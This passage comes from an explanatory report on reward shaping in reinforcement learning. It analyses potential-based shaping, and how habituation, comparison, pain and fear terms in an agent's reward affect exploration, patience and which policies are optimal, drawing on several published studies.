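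The proof assumes that the two estimates are accurate and that training does not settle on a policy that a small change would clearly improve. Forbes and colleagues consider the second assumption reasonable for any competent algorithm. The first is harder to meet early in training, when the estimates are poor, so they also tested a version that phases in the corrections.

### Same best policy, worse learning

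All these proofs concern which policy is best, but an agent with limited training time may never find that policy. For example, Forbes and colleagues trained agents on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with very rare rewards, using a bonus for unfamiliar situations as the shaping term. This bonus can change the optimal policy, so they compared it with several methods that leave that policy unchanged. None of the earlier methods did better than the uncorrected bonus.

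The worst result came from a method that gives the agent novelty bonuses throughout an episode and then takes them all back on the last step. To cancel the bonuses exactly, the final penalty has to offset the discounting in between. With γ at 0.99 and an episode of 1,000 steps, the penalty is about 23,000 times the discounted sum of the bonuses. Agents trained this way never scored a point, though each version was run only once. PIES did well at first, but it deteriorated as the bonus faded and never recovered. Its guarantee begins to apply only when the bonus is gone, and by then the agent had lost its incentive to explore.

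Forbes and colleagues report a significant improvement over the plain bonus only for the version of ADOPS with gradual corrections (p = 0.038, over 20 runs). This is modest evidence from one game, and they had tried several variants.

Even a perfect potential may not help if the agent's Q-values start too high or too low. The ideal choice for Φ is the value of each state under the best policy, because every best action then earns a shaped reward of zero and every other action earns less. Müller and Kudenko gave an agent this potential on a 25×25 grid. When all its Q-values started at 0, it learned quickly. When they started at 1 or at −1, it had not settled on a good route after 100,000 steps. If the starting values are too high, the agent has to try every action, possibly several times, before it can tell which ones are good. If they are too low, the first action it tries looks better than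 the untried ones, so it keeps choosing that action.

Starting values matter so much because shaping with a fixed potential has the same effect as changing them. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that an agent with such shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped agent whose Q-values start higher by Φ(s). The two agents also behave the same way if they choose actions by comparing Q-values, as the agents in this report's examples do. The shaping changes where learning starts, and its effect fades with enough experience. The proof covers agents that store their values in a table and does not automatically extend to neural networks.

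The head start can also mislead the agent for a while. Müller and Kudenko show that potentials which vary smoothly always reward some steps wrongly. If the potential is again minus the distance to the goal and γ is 0.9, an agent 20 squares away earns 2.9 for a step towards the goal, but it also earns 1.1 for a step away. If its Q-values started at 0 and it happens to step away first, that move now looks better than the untried move towards the goal. The same thing happens anywhere on this grid more than nine squares from the goal. This does no lasting harm to an agent that keeps exploring. Shifting the whole potential up or down only moves the problem to other squares. For example, adding 20 gives both steps the right sign at 20 squares, but a step towards the goal from five squares away then earns −0.6. The potential of the end states also has to stay at zero, so after a shift the last step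 of an episode may bring a large reward or penalty whether or not the episode ended well.

### What the theorem means for a human-like pause

A potential therefore cannot make a fully trained agent any more human-like than the task reward already does. It leaves the optimal policies unchanged, so if none of them is human-like, the trained agent won't be either. The same is true of ADOPS, and of PIES once the advice has faded. Human advice given through any of these methods can still affect how an agent explores, and it may influence which of several equally good policies the agent learns. If training stops early, the agent may still show traces of the advice, but more training could remove them.

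If an agent three steps from the goal pauses once out of caution at an unfamiliar object, as in the opening section, its return falls from 0.81 to 0.729, a loss of 0.081. An agent that learns well still does not pause when a shaping reward is added with minus the distance as the potential. Standing still for a step earns 0.3, but it also delays the shaping rewards that follow, so the total return is 3.729 with the pause and 3.81 without it.

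To get the pause, the designer has to use a term that changes the best policy, but no fixed bonus for every pause produces exactly one pause. If the bonus is below 0.081, the agent never pauses. If it is above 0.081, pausing once is better than walking on, but the agent then faces the same choice again, so it keeps pausing and never reaches the goal. The designer has to reward only the first pause for each object, and the agent's state has to include whether it has already paused. With a bonus of 0.1, pausing once is then worth 0.1 + 0.729 = 0.829, compared with 0.81 for walking on, so the agent pauses once and moves on. Anything that makes an old object count as new would restart the repeated pausing, much as the animated flowers caused a loop for the Pokémon agent.

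Ng and colleagues' theorem cannot justify that bonus, because the bonus is meant to make a policy optimal that the task reward ranks lower. The designer needs a separate reason to think that a pause is worth 0.081 of the task. If the reason is that unfamiliar objects are sometimes dangerous, the danger belongs in the task reward, and an agent that learns well will pause without shaping when the risk is large enough. The designer may instead think that people find a hesitant machine easier to live with, and then has to find out whether that is true and what else the agent does to collect the bonus.

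## What happens when an agent's reward includes habituation and comparison?

Dubey and colleagues built habituation and comparison into the rewards of simple agents to see whether these human tendencies would help with an ordinary task. If the tendencies helped, that might explain why people have them despite the misery they cause.

Habituation and comparison helped the agents, often by a lot. Some agents also developed odd habits, such as taking a longer route to their food. Under the learning rule, habituation also makes an agent much less willing to wait for a larger reward. Dubey and colleagues did not explore this effect. Their grids had only one kind of food, so the agents never had to choose between a smaller reward sooner and a larger one later.

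### Two motives in one formula

On each step, the agent learns from a weighted sum of three parts:

f = w₁r + w₂(r − Q(s, a)) + w₃(r − ρ)

The first part of the combined reward f is the task reward r. The habituation term, weighted by w₂, subtracts what the agent expected, measured by the Q-value of the action it just took. The comparison term, weighted by w₃, subtracts the *aspiration level* ρ, which the designer sets. If ρ is 0.9, a step with no reward counts as −0.9 in this term, and a meal worth 1 counts as 0.1. The agent uses f instead of r in the Q-learning update.

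To find useful weights, Dubey and colleagues used the kind of search that Singh and colleagues had introduced. They tried all 1,330 combinations of weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, along with a range of aspiration levels, learning rates and exploration rates. They scored each agent by the task reward it collected over its life, averaged over 100 environments, and reported the best agent of each kind. Every Q-value started at 0, and the discount factor was 0.99 throughout.

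### Four squares in a row

The simplest demonstration has four squares in a row. The agent starts at the left end and can step left, step right or stay. Food at the right end gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent spends there.

An ordinary agent, which learns from the task reward alone, wanders back and forth until it happens to reach the food. An agent with an aspiration of 0.95 gets a reward of −0.95 on its first square, which gives that square a negative value. The next square still has a value of 0, so the agent moves there, gets another −0.95 and moves on again. It reaches the food almost directly.

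In another run, the food moves from the right end to the left end at step 50. By then the agents value the food square very differently. Dubey and colleagues calculated where those values would settle with enough visits. The ordinary agent's value would settle at 100, because a reward of 1 on every step, discounted at 0.99, adds up to 1/(1 − 0.99). The comparing agent gets only 0.05 per step, so its value would settle at 5. An agent with both comparison and habituation gets 1.05 on its first visit but almost nothing once it expects the food, and its value would settle at 1.04.

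When the food disappeared, the ordinary agent stayed where it was and hadn't found the new food when the run ended at step 100. The comparing agent soon left, and the agent with both motives left even sooner.

Suppose the values have fully settled and the learning rate is 0.1. The ordinary agent's first step without food lowers its value from 100 to 99.9, and the value takes almost 700 steps to halve. The comparing agent's value also falls by 0.1 at first, but it starts at 5, so it takes only 52 steps to drop below 0, the value of an action the agent has never tried. If the agent also habituates, this takes 7 steps.

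### Food that moves around a larger grid

The main test of change used a 7×7 grid with walls, squares of poison worth −1, and sinkholes from which the agent could hardly escape. One move in ten was random. The agent lived for 5,000 steps, and every 1,250 steps the food moved to a different corner. The best agents of each kind scored as follows:

| What the agent's reward includes | Mean task reward | Standard deviation |
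|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 840 | 578 |
| Habituation | 1,483 | 767 |
| Comparison | 2,669 | 540 |
| Habituation and comparison | 2,846 | 588 |

The ordinary agent earned 840, less than it could have by going straight to the first food and never finding another. Adding comparison alone more than tripled the 840. Adding habituation as well gained another 177, only about twice the standard error of the difference between two averages of 100 environments. Dubey and colleagues also had far more combinations of settings to choose from for the agent with both motives, so part of that gain may be luck.

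Comparison helps even when the environment doesn't change. On a grid where the food stayed in place for a lifetime of 2,500 steps, the ordinary agent averaged 1,322, the habituating agent 1,447 and the comparing agent 2,097. Much of the apparent skill at coping with change may therefore come from being better at finding food.

### Why comparison works like optimism

When comparison is the only motive, the agent's reward is w₃r − w₃ρ, which is the task reward multiplied by one constant and reduced by another. As the previous section explained, neither step changes the best policy in a task that never ends. These tasks never end, because the agent's life goes on after each meal, so comparison can only affect how the agent learns.

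Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and starting values makes this exact. With a fixed learning rate, an agent with aspiration ρ whose Q-values start at 0 makes the same choices as an ordinary agent whose Q-values start at ρ/(1 − γ), which is 95 for an aspiration of 0.95. On this scale, both agents in the four-square world value the food square at 100, but the optimistic agent values everything it hasn't tried at 95. It therefore keeps trying new squares until it finds food, and gives up on an empty square once that square's value has dropped from 100 to below 95, which again takes 52 steps.

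Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, make this argument for neural networks as well as tables. They also tested the idea in a maze where the agent was rewarded only for reaching the opposite corner. Subtracting a constant from every reward helped more than adding a bonus for rarely visited places. Such a bonus arrives only after the agent has tried something new, whereas optimism makes the untried option attractive beforehand. *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) later applies the idea and explains that a designer doesn't have to start the network's values high, because lowering the reward lowers the values it has to learn.

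Dubey and colleagues nevertheless report that comparison does not reduce to optimistic starting values. Algebraically, it does if the aspiration is fixed, the task is endless, and the ordinary agent starts at exactly ρ/(1 − γ). A different starting value or a changing aspiration would change the result. In the moving-food experiment, the best comparing agent had a fixed aspiration of 0.9 and a fixed learning rate, so an ordinary agent that started with every value at 90 should match its 2,669, apart from chance differences.

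This is a problem for a designer who hopes comparison offers something new, but less of a problem for the explanation of why humans compare. An animal may have no way to be born with high expectations of every place it has never seen, and measuring each meal against a standard would give it the same push to explore.

### Aspirations that are too low or too high

A low aspiration has the opposite effect. Dubey and colleagues give the example of an agent with an aspiration of −0.1, which receives a subjective reward of 0.1 on every step that brings no objective reward. The agent comes to value empty squares it has visited above squares it hasn't, so it keeps collecting positive subjective reward on familiar squares and will probably never find the food.

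Food would still be far better for this agent under its own reward. Sitting on an empty square forever is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, and sitting on the food would be worth 110. The best policy has not changed, and enough random exploration would lead the agent to it. This is a learning failure, the same one an ordinary agent would have if its values all started at −10.

Dubey and colleagues found that a high aspiration could lead an agent to take a needlessly long route to food. They put agents on a 13×13 grid and moved them to a random square after each meal. Over 12,500 steps, agents with only the comparison motive averaged 103 in task reward, while those with both habituation and comparison averaged 130. To find out why the comparison-only agents did worse, the researchers removed the poison and sinkholes, always returned the agent to its starting square, and examined the route it had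 learned. From the square immediately to the left of the food, the agent took three steps to reach it instead of one step right.

The researchers suggest that the agent had developed an aversion to the food. Every visit to the starting square brought a small negative reward, so the value of that square kept falling. Since eating always sent the agent back there, the value of eating fell too.

The effect also appeared in the four-square world when the agent returned to the left end after each meal and had an aspiration of 0.6, rather than 0.2, the best value for that world. At step 20, the agent had learned to go right from every square. By step 60, it preferred to go left from the first square and stay on the second. At step 100, it was going right from every square again. An agent that also habituated never switched away from going right.

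An agent in this world can eat at most once every three steps, so its task reward averages at most a third per step. Measured against 0.6, even perfect behaviour brings a negative reward on average. The values of the right moves keep falling, while the values of moves the agent has seldom made stay closer to 0, so those moves start to seem better and the agent tries them until their values fall too. The constant penalty is the same whatever the agent does, so going straight to the food is still the best policy, and straying from it is another learning failure. The agent's recovery by step 100 fits this explanation, but the run was too short for the values to settle, so the agent might have strayed again later.

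The explanation doesn't work so well for the large grid, where the aspiration was only 0.001. If the agent never ate again, a square's value could fall no lower than −0.001/(1 − 0.99) = −0.1, on a scale where a meal is worth 1, so going back to the start could cancel out at most a tenth of the meal. Another possibility is that the agent's estimates were too inaccurate to distinguish the long route from the short one. At a discount factor of 0.99, two extra steps reduce the value of getting there by about 2 percent. With random moves and a high learning rate of 0.5, the estimates could easily be off by more than that.

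In all these grid worlds, the best fixed aspiration was below the average reward per step that a good agent could collect. The best aspiration was 0.9 where the agent could sit on the food, 0.05 on the small grid that moved it after each meal, and 0.001 on the large one. To choose an aspiration in advance, a designer has to know roughly how well the agent will eventually do.

### How habituation makes an agent impatient

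Unlike comparison, habituation can change the best policy. Putting the whole reward into the Q-learning update gives

δ = (w₁ + w₂ + w₃)r − w₃ρ − w₂Q(s, a) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The current estimate Q(s, a) now appears twice, once because the agent habituates and once because Q-learning always subtracts it. The estimate settles when δ averages zero. Collecting the two terms on one side gives

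(1 + w₂)Q(s, a) = (w₁ + w₂ + w₃)r − w₃ρ + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Dividing both sides by 1 + w₂ leaves the value of the next state multiplied by γ/(1 + w₂) instead of γ, so the agent behaves like an ordinary agent with that lower discount factor. The reward is also rescaled and shifted, but in an endless task this doesn't change the best policy.

With γ = 0.99 and w₂ = 1, the effective discount factor is 0.495. In the four-square world, with w₁ = 0, w₂ = w₃ = 1 and an aspiration of 0.95, the formula gives the food square a value of 0.525/(1 − 0.495) = 1.04, which matches the figure Dubey and colleagues report. They don't draw the conclusion about discounting, and they list how discounting interacts with expectations and comparisons as a question for future work.

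Suppose an agent with w₂ = 1 and no comparison term can take a reward of 1 now or a reward of 3 three steps later, and either choice ends the episode. Under the task reward, waiting is worth 3 × 0.99³ = 2.91, so the agent should wait. With habituation, waiting is worth 3 × 0.495³ = 0.36 in the same units, so the agent takes the immediate reward. The later reward would have to be more than eight times as large as the immediate one for the agent to wait.

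This changes the optimum, since an agent that explored both options perfectly would still take the smaller reward. The experiments couldn't have shown this because every meal was worth 1. When all food is equally good, reaching it sooner is better at any discount factor, so patient and impatient agents go to the same place.

The size of the effect depends on the weight w₂. In the moving-food experiment, the best agent with both motives had w₂ = 0.1, which lowers its discount factor only to 0.9. On the large grid, the best weight was 0.6, which lowers the discount factor to 0.62. Any reward that adds to this formula, as the pain model in *Exploration Through Introspection* (2026) does, makes the agent impatient in the same way if it keeps the habituation term.

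This happens because Dubey and colleagues left the value of the next state out of their habituation term so that it would capture short-sighted expectations. The δ in ordinary Q-learning is a full prediction error, which includes that value. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, considers an agent that seeks the full error. The intermediate estimates cancel along any path, much as potentials do, leaving the value of the policy minus the agent's starting estimate. As long as the estimates stay fixed or change slowly, pursuing prediction errors leads to the same policy as pursuing the task reward.

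Using the full error in the habituation term would keep the discount factor at 0.99. But in the four-square example, the food square's value would then settle at about 52 instead of 1.04, and the agent would take hundreds of steps to give up on it. The agent's impatience and its quick departure from an empty square both come from giving the future less weight, so a designer can't remove the impatience without also slowing the departure.

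The resulting behavior isn't very human either. Gershman cites experiments in which people preferred payments that rose over time, even when this lowered the total. An ordinary agent with a discount factor of 0.99 is almost indifferent between payments of 1, 2 and 3 on successive steps, which it values at 5.92, and the same payments in reverse, which it values at 5.96. With habituation at full weight, these values become 2.7 and 4.2, so the agent clearly prefers falling payments. Gershman also cites a gambling study in which people's moment-to-moment well-being tracked their recent prediction errors, so the habituation term may resemble a human feeling while pushing the agent's choices away from human ones.

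### Dissatisfied agents with good results

Dubey and colleagues also tested comparison in bandit tasks, where the agent repeatedly chooses among ten options, each of which gives a random reward around its own average. The agent's choice doesn't affect which options are available next, so it has no routes to learn and no starting square to avoid.

When the best option averaged 1 and the others ranged from −1 to 0.9, an ordinary agent collected 4,384 over 5,000 choices. An agent with a fixed aspiration of 3.5 collected 4,649, and one whose aspiration rose from 2 to 3.5 early on collected 4,796. The upper confidence bound method, a standard exploration method that adds a bonus for options the agent has tried less often, collected the most, at 4,876.

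When the options were nearly equal, comparison did not help the agents collect more. The other nine options now averaged between 0.87 and 0.97. The ordinary agent collected 4,792, the agent with a fixed aspiration 4,786 and the agent with a changing aspiration 4,791. But the fixed-aspiration agent had 3.5 subtracted from every payment, so its subjective reward was about −12,700. Dubey and colleagues call this the "paradox of choice" and describe the agents as very unhappy, assuming that subjective reward represents happiness.

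This failure is odd because the agents chose about as well as before. It matters if subjective reward really is something like happiness, though the researchers treat that idea as a simplification. It also matters to a designer who uses subjective reward to monitor performance, who would have judged the agent with an aspiration of −0.1 a success and this one a severe failure.

Comparison helped again when the researchers shuffled the options halfway through. The agent with a fixed aspiration scored 4,561, compared with 4,191 for the ordinary agent. After the shuffle, the agents that used comparison also outperformed the upper confidence bound method, whose standard version assumes that the options stay the same.

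In the last test, the averages drifted a little on every step. The ordinary agent collected 32,220 and the best agent with a fixed aspiration collected 30,880. Dubey and colleagues take this as evidence that a fixed aspiration is harmful in a constantly changing world, but the gap more likely came from the learning rates, which were 0.8 for the ordinary agent and 0.1 for the comparing one. In a bandit, subtracting a constant from the reward has the same effect as starting every value higher by that amount, and this effect wears off early in a life of 5,000 steps. A comparing agent with a learning rate of 0.8 should therefore have done about as well as the ordinary agent.

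No choice of starting values can imitate a rising aspiration. The best agent in the drifting world collected 34,609 in task reward with an aspiration that began at 1.5 and rose by 0.005 on every step. If it hadn't tried an option for 1,000 steps, that option's value was still based on the earlier, lower aspiration, which made it look up to 5 points better than it would have under the current one. The agent therefore kept returning to neglected options, which was useful when any of them might have improved. By the end, its aspiration had reached 26.5, while its task reward averaged about 7 per step.

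### Do the repairs work?

Dubey and colleagues offer two fixes for the detours on the large grid. One is to add habituation, which raised the comparing agent's average from 132 to 145 in the simplified version. They attribute this gain to habituation limiting how negative the starting square's value can become. In the four-square world, with both weights at 1 and an aspiration of 0.6, a square that never leads to food settles at about −0.6 with habituation, compared with −60 under comparison alone.

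At an aspiration of 0.001, however, the starting square could never become very negative. The lower discount factor may explain more. With the weight of 0.6 that worked best on the original large grid, each extra step reduces the food's value to the agent by 38 percent instead of 1 percent, so the short route stands out. If that is how the repair works, it is safe only where the nearest food is also the best.

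Their other repair is to start with the best fixed aspiration and lower it by 10 percent halfway through the agent's life. They say this beats adding habituation, but they print the same mean (145.15) and standard deviation (11.13) for both agents. Two different agents are very unlikely to match to two decimal places on both numbers, so one pair is probably a copying error. The printed results therefore don't show that lowering the aspiration works better. An agent that combined all three parts of the reward scored 152.65, higher than either.

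The size of the change is another reason for doubt. Ten percent of 0.001 is 0.0001 per step, which adds up to 0.01, or a hundredth of a meal, even over an endless discounted future. So small a change seems unlikely to add 13 meals to the agent's life. Dubey and colleagues have made their source code public, so someone could rerun the experiment to check.

Even if lowering the aspiration does work, the designer has to know when to do it, since the best schedule went down on the large grid but up in the drifting bandit. *Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets* (2024) describes a method that adjusts aspirations automatically. The designer sets one target for the total reward of an episode, and each state gets an aspiration between that target and the best Q-value available there. While the agent falls short of the target, its aspirations stay high and it explores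 more. Once it reaches the target, they drop to the best Q-values and it explores less. The aspiration controls exploration and is not part of the agent's reward. An agent of this kind should also start exploring again if its food moves and its returns fall, although the designer still has to choose a sensible target.

### Simple agents that nobody ran

Choosing the best of many candidates also favours those that scored well by chance. For an ordinary agent with a fixed learning rate, the weight on the task reward doesn't affect behaviour, because it multiplies every Q-value by the same number. Yet the search picked a weight of 0.3 in one stationary world, 0.7 in another and 0.9 in a third, differences that can only be due to chance. Dubey and colleagues say they compared the agents on the same 100 environments they had used for the search, so the winning scores are probably a little too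 high. Agents with more settings to vary had more chances to score well by luck. This can't explain the large gains from comparison, but it could account for some of the small differences between agents that combine several motives.

The comparison with ordinary agents has a bigger gap. The researchers tuned every agent's learning rate and exploration but kept the discount factor at 0.99. That put the ordinary agent at a disadvantage in the moving-food world, where the high discount factor made it so slow to give up on an empty square. The best agent with habituation alone had w₂ = 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.9. Under the update rule, it makes the same choices as an ordinary agent with a discount factor of 0.52 and a learning rate of 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.71. A rate above 1 means each update overshoots the new evidence, and the search for a fixed learning rate stopped at 0.9. So no ordinary agent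 in the study had the settings that would have matched the habituating agent's 1,483.

A fair test would give the ordinary agent optimistic starting values and let the search also tune its discount factor and learning rate. If the aspiration and learning rate are fixed, such an agent can reproduce every choice made by an agent with habituation, comparison or both. A designer who wanted only better performance could set these parameters directly, and would at least notice when a lower discount factor was making the agent settle for less reward.

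## What happens when pain, fear or curiosity is built into the reward?

Petrowski and Gašić subtracted one more term, which they call pain, from the reward that combines habituation and comparison. In *Exploration Through Introspection*, the best agents with this term collected more than two and a half times as much food as agents that learned from the task reward alone. But the pain model those agents used subtracts practically the same number on every step, whatever happens to the agent.

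Fear and curiosity rewards do respond to the agent's surroundings, and they have caused stranger behaviour. One fear penalty made it worthwhile for agents to end their own episodes, and a curiosity bonus led other agents to enter lava.

### A belief about being in pain

The agent does not receive pain from the environment. It infers pain with a hidden Markov model, a standard method for estimating a state that nobody can observe from signals that they can. Here the hidden state is either "pain" or "no pain". On each step the agent works out its "happiness", the weighted sum of task reward, habituation and comparison described in the previous section. Happiness below zero counts as a noxious signal, and anything else counts as harmless. From these signals the agent updates b, its estimated probability of being in pain, and it learns from

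well-being = happiness − w₄b

Petrowski and Gašić adapted two versions of the model from earlier work on human pain:

| Probability | "Normal" pain | "Chronic" pain |
|---|---|---|
| Pain continues to the next step | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Pain begins on the next step | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Noxious signal when in pain | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Noxious signal when not in pain | 0.1 | 0.6 |

They tested the agents in a moving-food world like the one in the previous section, again with a life of 5,000 steps. A similar search over settings found the best agent of each kind, scored by average task reward over 300 runs:

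| Rest of the reward | No pain | Normal pain | Chronic pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 1,586.5 | 3,101.8 | 4,142.5 |
| Task reward and habituation | 2,371.0 | 3,814.0 | 4,214.6 |
| Comparison only | 4,171.1 | 4,173.1 | 4,178.1 |
| All three | 4,194.6 | 4,210.0 | 4,235.5 |

Adding pain to the reward helps a lot when the reward has no comparison term, but hardly at all when it has one. This is what we would expect if pain served the same function as comparison.

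### Chronic pain ignores the world

A hidden Markov model updates its belief in two stages. It first allows for the chance that the state has changed since the last step. With the chronic probabilities, that gives

b′ = 0.8b + 0.7(1 − b) = 0.7 + 0.1b

The agent then adjusts b′ based on how much more likely the new signal is when the agent is in pain than when it isn't. In the chronic model, a noxious signal has a probability of 0.6 whether or not the agent is in pain, so the signal gives no evidence about pain and the adjustment leaves b′ unchanged. The belief settles where b = 0.7 + 0.1b, at 0.7/0.9, or about 0.778. It starts at 0.777, so it moves by less than 0.001 over the agent's life.

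Petrowski and Gašić acknowledge that their chronic model approximates a constant decrement, much like a fixed aspiration level. Their published weights show how close the match is. The agent that scored 4,142.5 had a weight of 0.7 on the task reward r and 0.9 on pain, so it learned from

0.7r − 0.9 × 0.778 = 0.7(r − 1)

This is a comparison term with an aspiration of 1. The best agent with only a comparison term also had an aspiration of 1, and the same learning rate and exploration rate. The two agents should make nearly the same choices, and their scores, 4,142.5 and 4,171.1, differ by less than 1 percent. Subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the best policy in an endless task, so the pain can only have affected how the agents learned.

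The negative well-being follows from the same sum. The agent gets −0.7 on every empty square and 0 on the food. It spent about 858 steps away from food, so its well-being ended at about −600 despite its high score. Petrowski and Gašić plotted well-being for the chronic agent that also habituates and found the same pattern. Well-being was negative until the agent reached the food, rose to about zero, then dropped again when the food moved. They compare this to the short-lived relief that painkillers or addictive substances bring.

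The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the food does not relieve the pain. The agent's belief that it is in pain stays just as high while it eats. The food reward matches the penalty in size only because the search selected weights that made them equal. With other weights the agents did badly. Across the search, the chronic agents had the worst results of all those that combined task reward with habituation, probably because many of them had a penalty far larger than the food reward. With a weight of 0.1 on the task reward and 1 on pain, for example, food brings −0.68 and an empty square −0.78. The agent then strays from its food, like the agents in the previous section whose aspirations were too high.

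### How much self-awareness is left?

Petrowski and Gašić present the model as a form of self-awareness, in which the agent infers its own internal state. That description hardly applies to the chronic agent, because its belief carries no information about the agent and a designer could replace the whole model with the number 0.778.

The normal model can respond to signals, but the agent that scored 3,101.8 never received a noxious one. It had no habituation or comparison term, so its happiness never fell below zero and its belief settled at about 0.054. Its weights were 0.1 on the task reward and 1 on pain, which gave it, too, a fixed aspiration, of about 0.54. The search allowed no higher ratio of pain weight to task weight. This row of the table therefore mostly compares an aspiration fixed at 0.54 with one that could reach 1, rather than normal with chronic pain. The agents also had very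 different learning rates, 0.9 and 0.1.

When the normal agent habituates, a disappointing step can make its happiness negative. One noxious signal raises the belief from 0.054 to about 0.67, and one harmless signal then brings it back below 0.08. With these probabilities, the normal model behaves more like a switch than like the filter Petrowski and Gašić describe, which smooths happiness into a stable belief. The belief does at least track whether the agent's last step was a disappointment.

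Even so, the agent's belief that it is in pain can't be right or wrong, because there is no separate fact about whether it is in pain. The belief affects the reward but isn't part of the state on which the agent bases its choices, so the agent can't act differently depending on whether it believes it is in pain. *Artificial Emotion* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to give machines emotion-like states, defines such states by their role in a system's processing and notes that this does not imply the system feels anything in a human-like way. By that standard, the normal agent with habituation has a crude artificial emotion, while the chronic agent has only a constant value in its place.

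### Fear that remembers

Designers usually add fear to stop an agent from repeating a disastrous mistake. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli et al., 2016) describes how agents with neural networks tend to forget disasters they have learned to avoid. Once the agent behaves safely, it stops collecting examples of accidents, the old examples drop out of its training data, and its policy can drift back towards the actions that caused accidents.

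Their remedy is a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability F(s) that state s will lead to a catastrophe within a few steps. The agent learns from r − λF(s′), where λ sets the strength of the fear. After each catastrophe, the program stores the states just before it in a danger buffer and keeps them there. Half of every training batch for the fear model comes from that buffer and half from a buffer of safe states, so the model keeps training on past catastrophes even when new ones become rare.

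In a toy problem called Adventure Seeker, an agent earns more reward the higher it stands on a hill, but falls off and dies if it goes too far. An ordinary agent learned to stop in time, but then began always walking uphill and kept dying periodically. Every agent with intrinsic fear, a penalty for being near danger, stopped dying within 14 runs. Showing an ordinary agent its past falls more often did not help, so the penalty seems to have mattered.

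How many moves before a failure must be labeled dangerous depends on the task. When Lipton and colleagues trained an agent to balance a pole on a cart, warnings that began five moves before a fall came too late for the agent to prevent it, so they had to label the last 20 moves as dangerous. In the Atari game Seaquest, fearful agents scored higher than ordinary ones but died about as often. The researchers suspect that the agents had learned to trade lives for points, which would be an unintended strategy if the aim was caution.

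Lipton and colleagues also proved a limit on how much reward an agent can lose by being afraid. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger states, the best policy under fear loses at most λε of average reward. This keeps the possible loss small when the fear is mild, but for Adventure Seeker they set λ to 40. If the best policy there spent 2.5 percent of its time near the edge, the limit would be 1, which is already the most that any policy could lose.

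### Fear from a driver's pulse

McDuff and Kapoor (2018), in *Visceral Machines*, took their fear signal from people. Four drivers steered a simulated car through a maze for about 20 minutes each, wearing a pulse sensor on one finger. When a person is startled or anxious, the body sends blood away from the extremities and the pulse wave in the finger shrinks, sometimes before a collision happens. McDuff and Kapoor trained a network to predict the size of the pulse wave from the view through the windscreen, on a scale from 0 (aroused) to 1 (calm). They then trained a self-driving car on a mixture:

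reward = w × task reward + (1 − w) × predicted calm

The task was to drive fast, get far from the start, or reach a goal, and a collision carried a penalty of 10 and ended the episode. Over 10 runs, a weight w of about 0.25 gave the best combination of fast learning and good driving. Training with that weight also worked better than training with a simpler reward for keeping away from walls, which suggests that the network had learned about more than distance, perhaps including the risk of sharp turns at speed.

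When the task had a low weight in the reward, the car moved very little and stayed safe. The low weight changed which behavior was optimal. The car earns reward at every step for a view with a calm predicted pulse, so when it has little to gain from driving, it does best by finding such a view and keeping it.

McDuff and Kapoor also tried fading the calm reward, giving it full weight in the first episode, half in the second, a third in the third and so on. The cars quickly learned not to crash and then learned the task, and their episodes lasted longer than under the best fixed weight. As with other shaping that fades out, the fear does not produce lasting caution, except where crashing is bad for the task anyway.

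### A penalty that made dying worthwhile

*Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to make agents fear a danger without experiencing it, as a child may learn to fear a hot stove from a parent's warning. The agent had to find a goal in a simulated street scene. Stepping into the road ended the episode but carried no penalty, so the agent had no direct signal that it had done anything wrong.

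The researchers trained a memory network on 38 short sequences of an agent approaching the danger and 38 of an agent moving safely. During training, the agent received a penalty whenever its last few steps resembled the dangerous sequences closely enough to pass a threshold. The researchers compared this with an earlier method that recognised danger from single images.

The single-image method backfired because it penalised the agent on every step, even when nothing dangerous was near. Episodes averaged 61 steps, down from 115 without fear. Sanchez and colleagues recognised that this penalised staying alive and made ending the episode the best choice. Their figures imply a penalty of about 0.49 per step, while finding the goal could never earn more than 1. Unless the goal was a step or two away, the agent lost least by walking into the road and dying, which the fear penalty was meant to prevent.

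The new method avoided the constant penalty. Agents survived for 129 steps with a low threshold, 135 with a middle one, and 108 with a high one, which punished only close matches. None of them learned the task. Their average task reward was between 0.000 and 0.001, compared with 0.769 for an earlier method that started from a known good policy. Sanchez and colleagues say their agent can solve such environments, but these averages, from five runs per setting, support only the claim that some fearful agents survived slightly longer.

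### After the danger has gone

People who have had a bad experience somewhere may avoid the place for years after it has become safe. The closest test of this in artificial agents is *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Prasad, 2026), a single-author preprint. Prasad tries to reproduce seven psychiatric disorders by adjusting one part of the reward, or the discount factor, at a time.

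To imitate post-traumatic stress, Prasad put a square that gave a shock on the short route to the goal and left a long, safe detour open. The stronger the shock, the further the agents stayed from the square. To imitate anxiety, he penalised agents for having a threat in view. Without the penalty, agents chose a valuable goal behind a lava-lined corridor 73 percent of the time, and with the strongest penalty they never chose it. A penalty of the same size and frequency that was unrelated to the threat produced little avoidance, so the agents were responding to the threat and not just to being punished.

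Prasad then removed the shaping terms. Agents that he had rewarded for taking a "drug" or for compulsive checking stopped doing so, but those with simulated anxiety or trauma kept avoiding the feared situation until he exposed them to it gradually, much as a therapist might.

The traumatised agent kept taking the detour after the shock ended, but the explanation for this changed. While the shock was strong enough to outweigh the detour's extra length, the detour was the best policy. Afterwards it was a learning failure, because the short route was now better and the agent never tried it. Suppose the short route is now worth 0.8 and the detour 0.6, but a Q-learning agent still values the short route at −1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the agent must take the short route 21 times before its estimate rises above 0.6. If it chooses among four actions at random 1 percent of the time, it takes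 the short route once in 400 opportunities on average, so it needs about 8,400 opportunities to make those 21 trips. Graded exposure makes the agent take them without relying on random choices.

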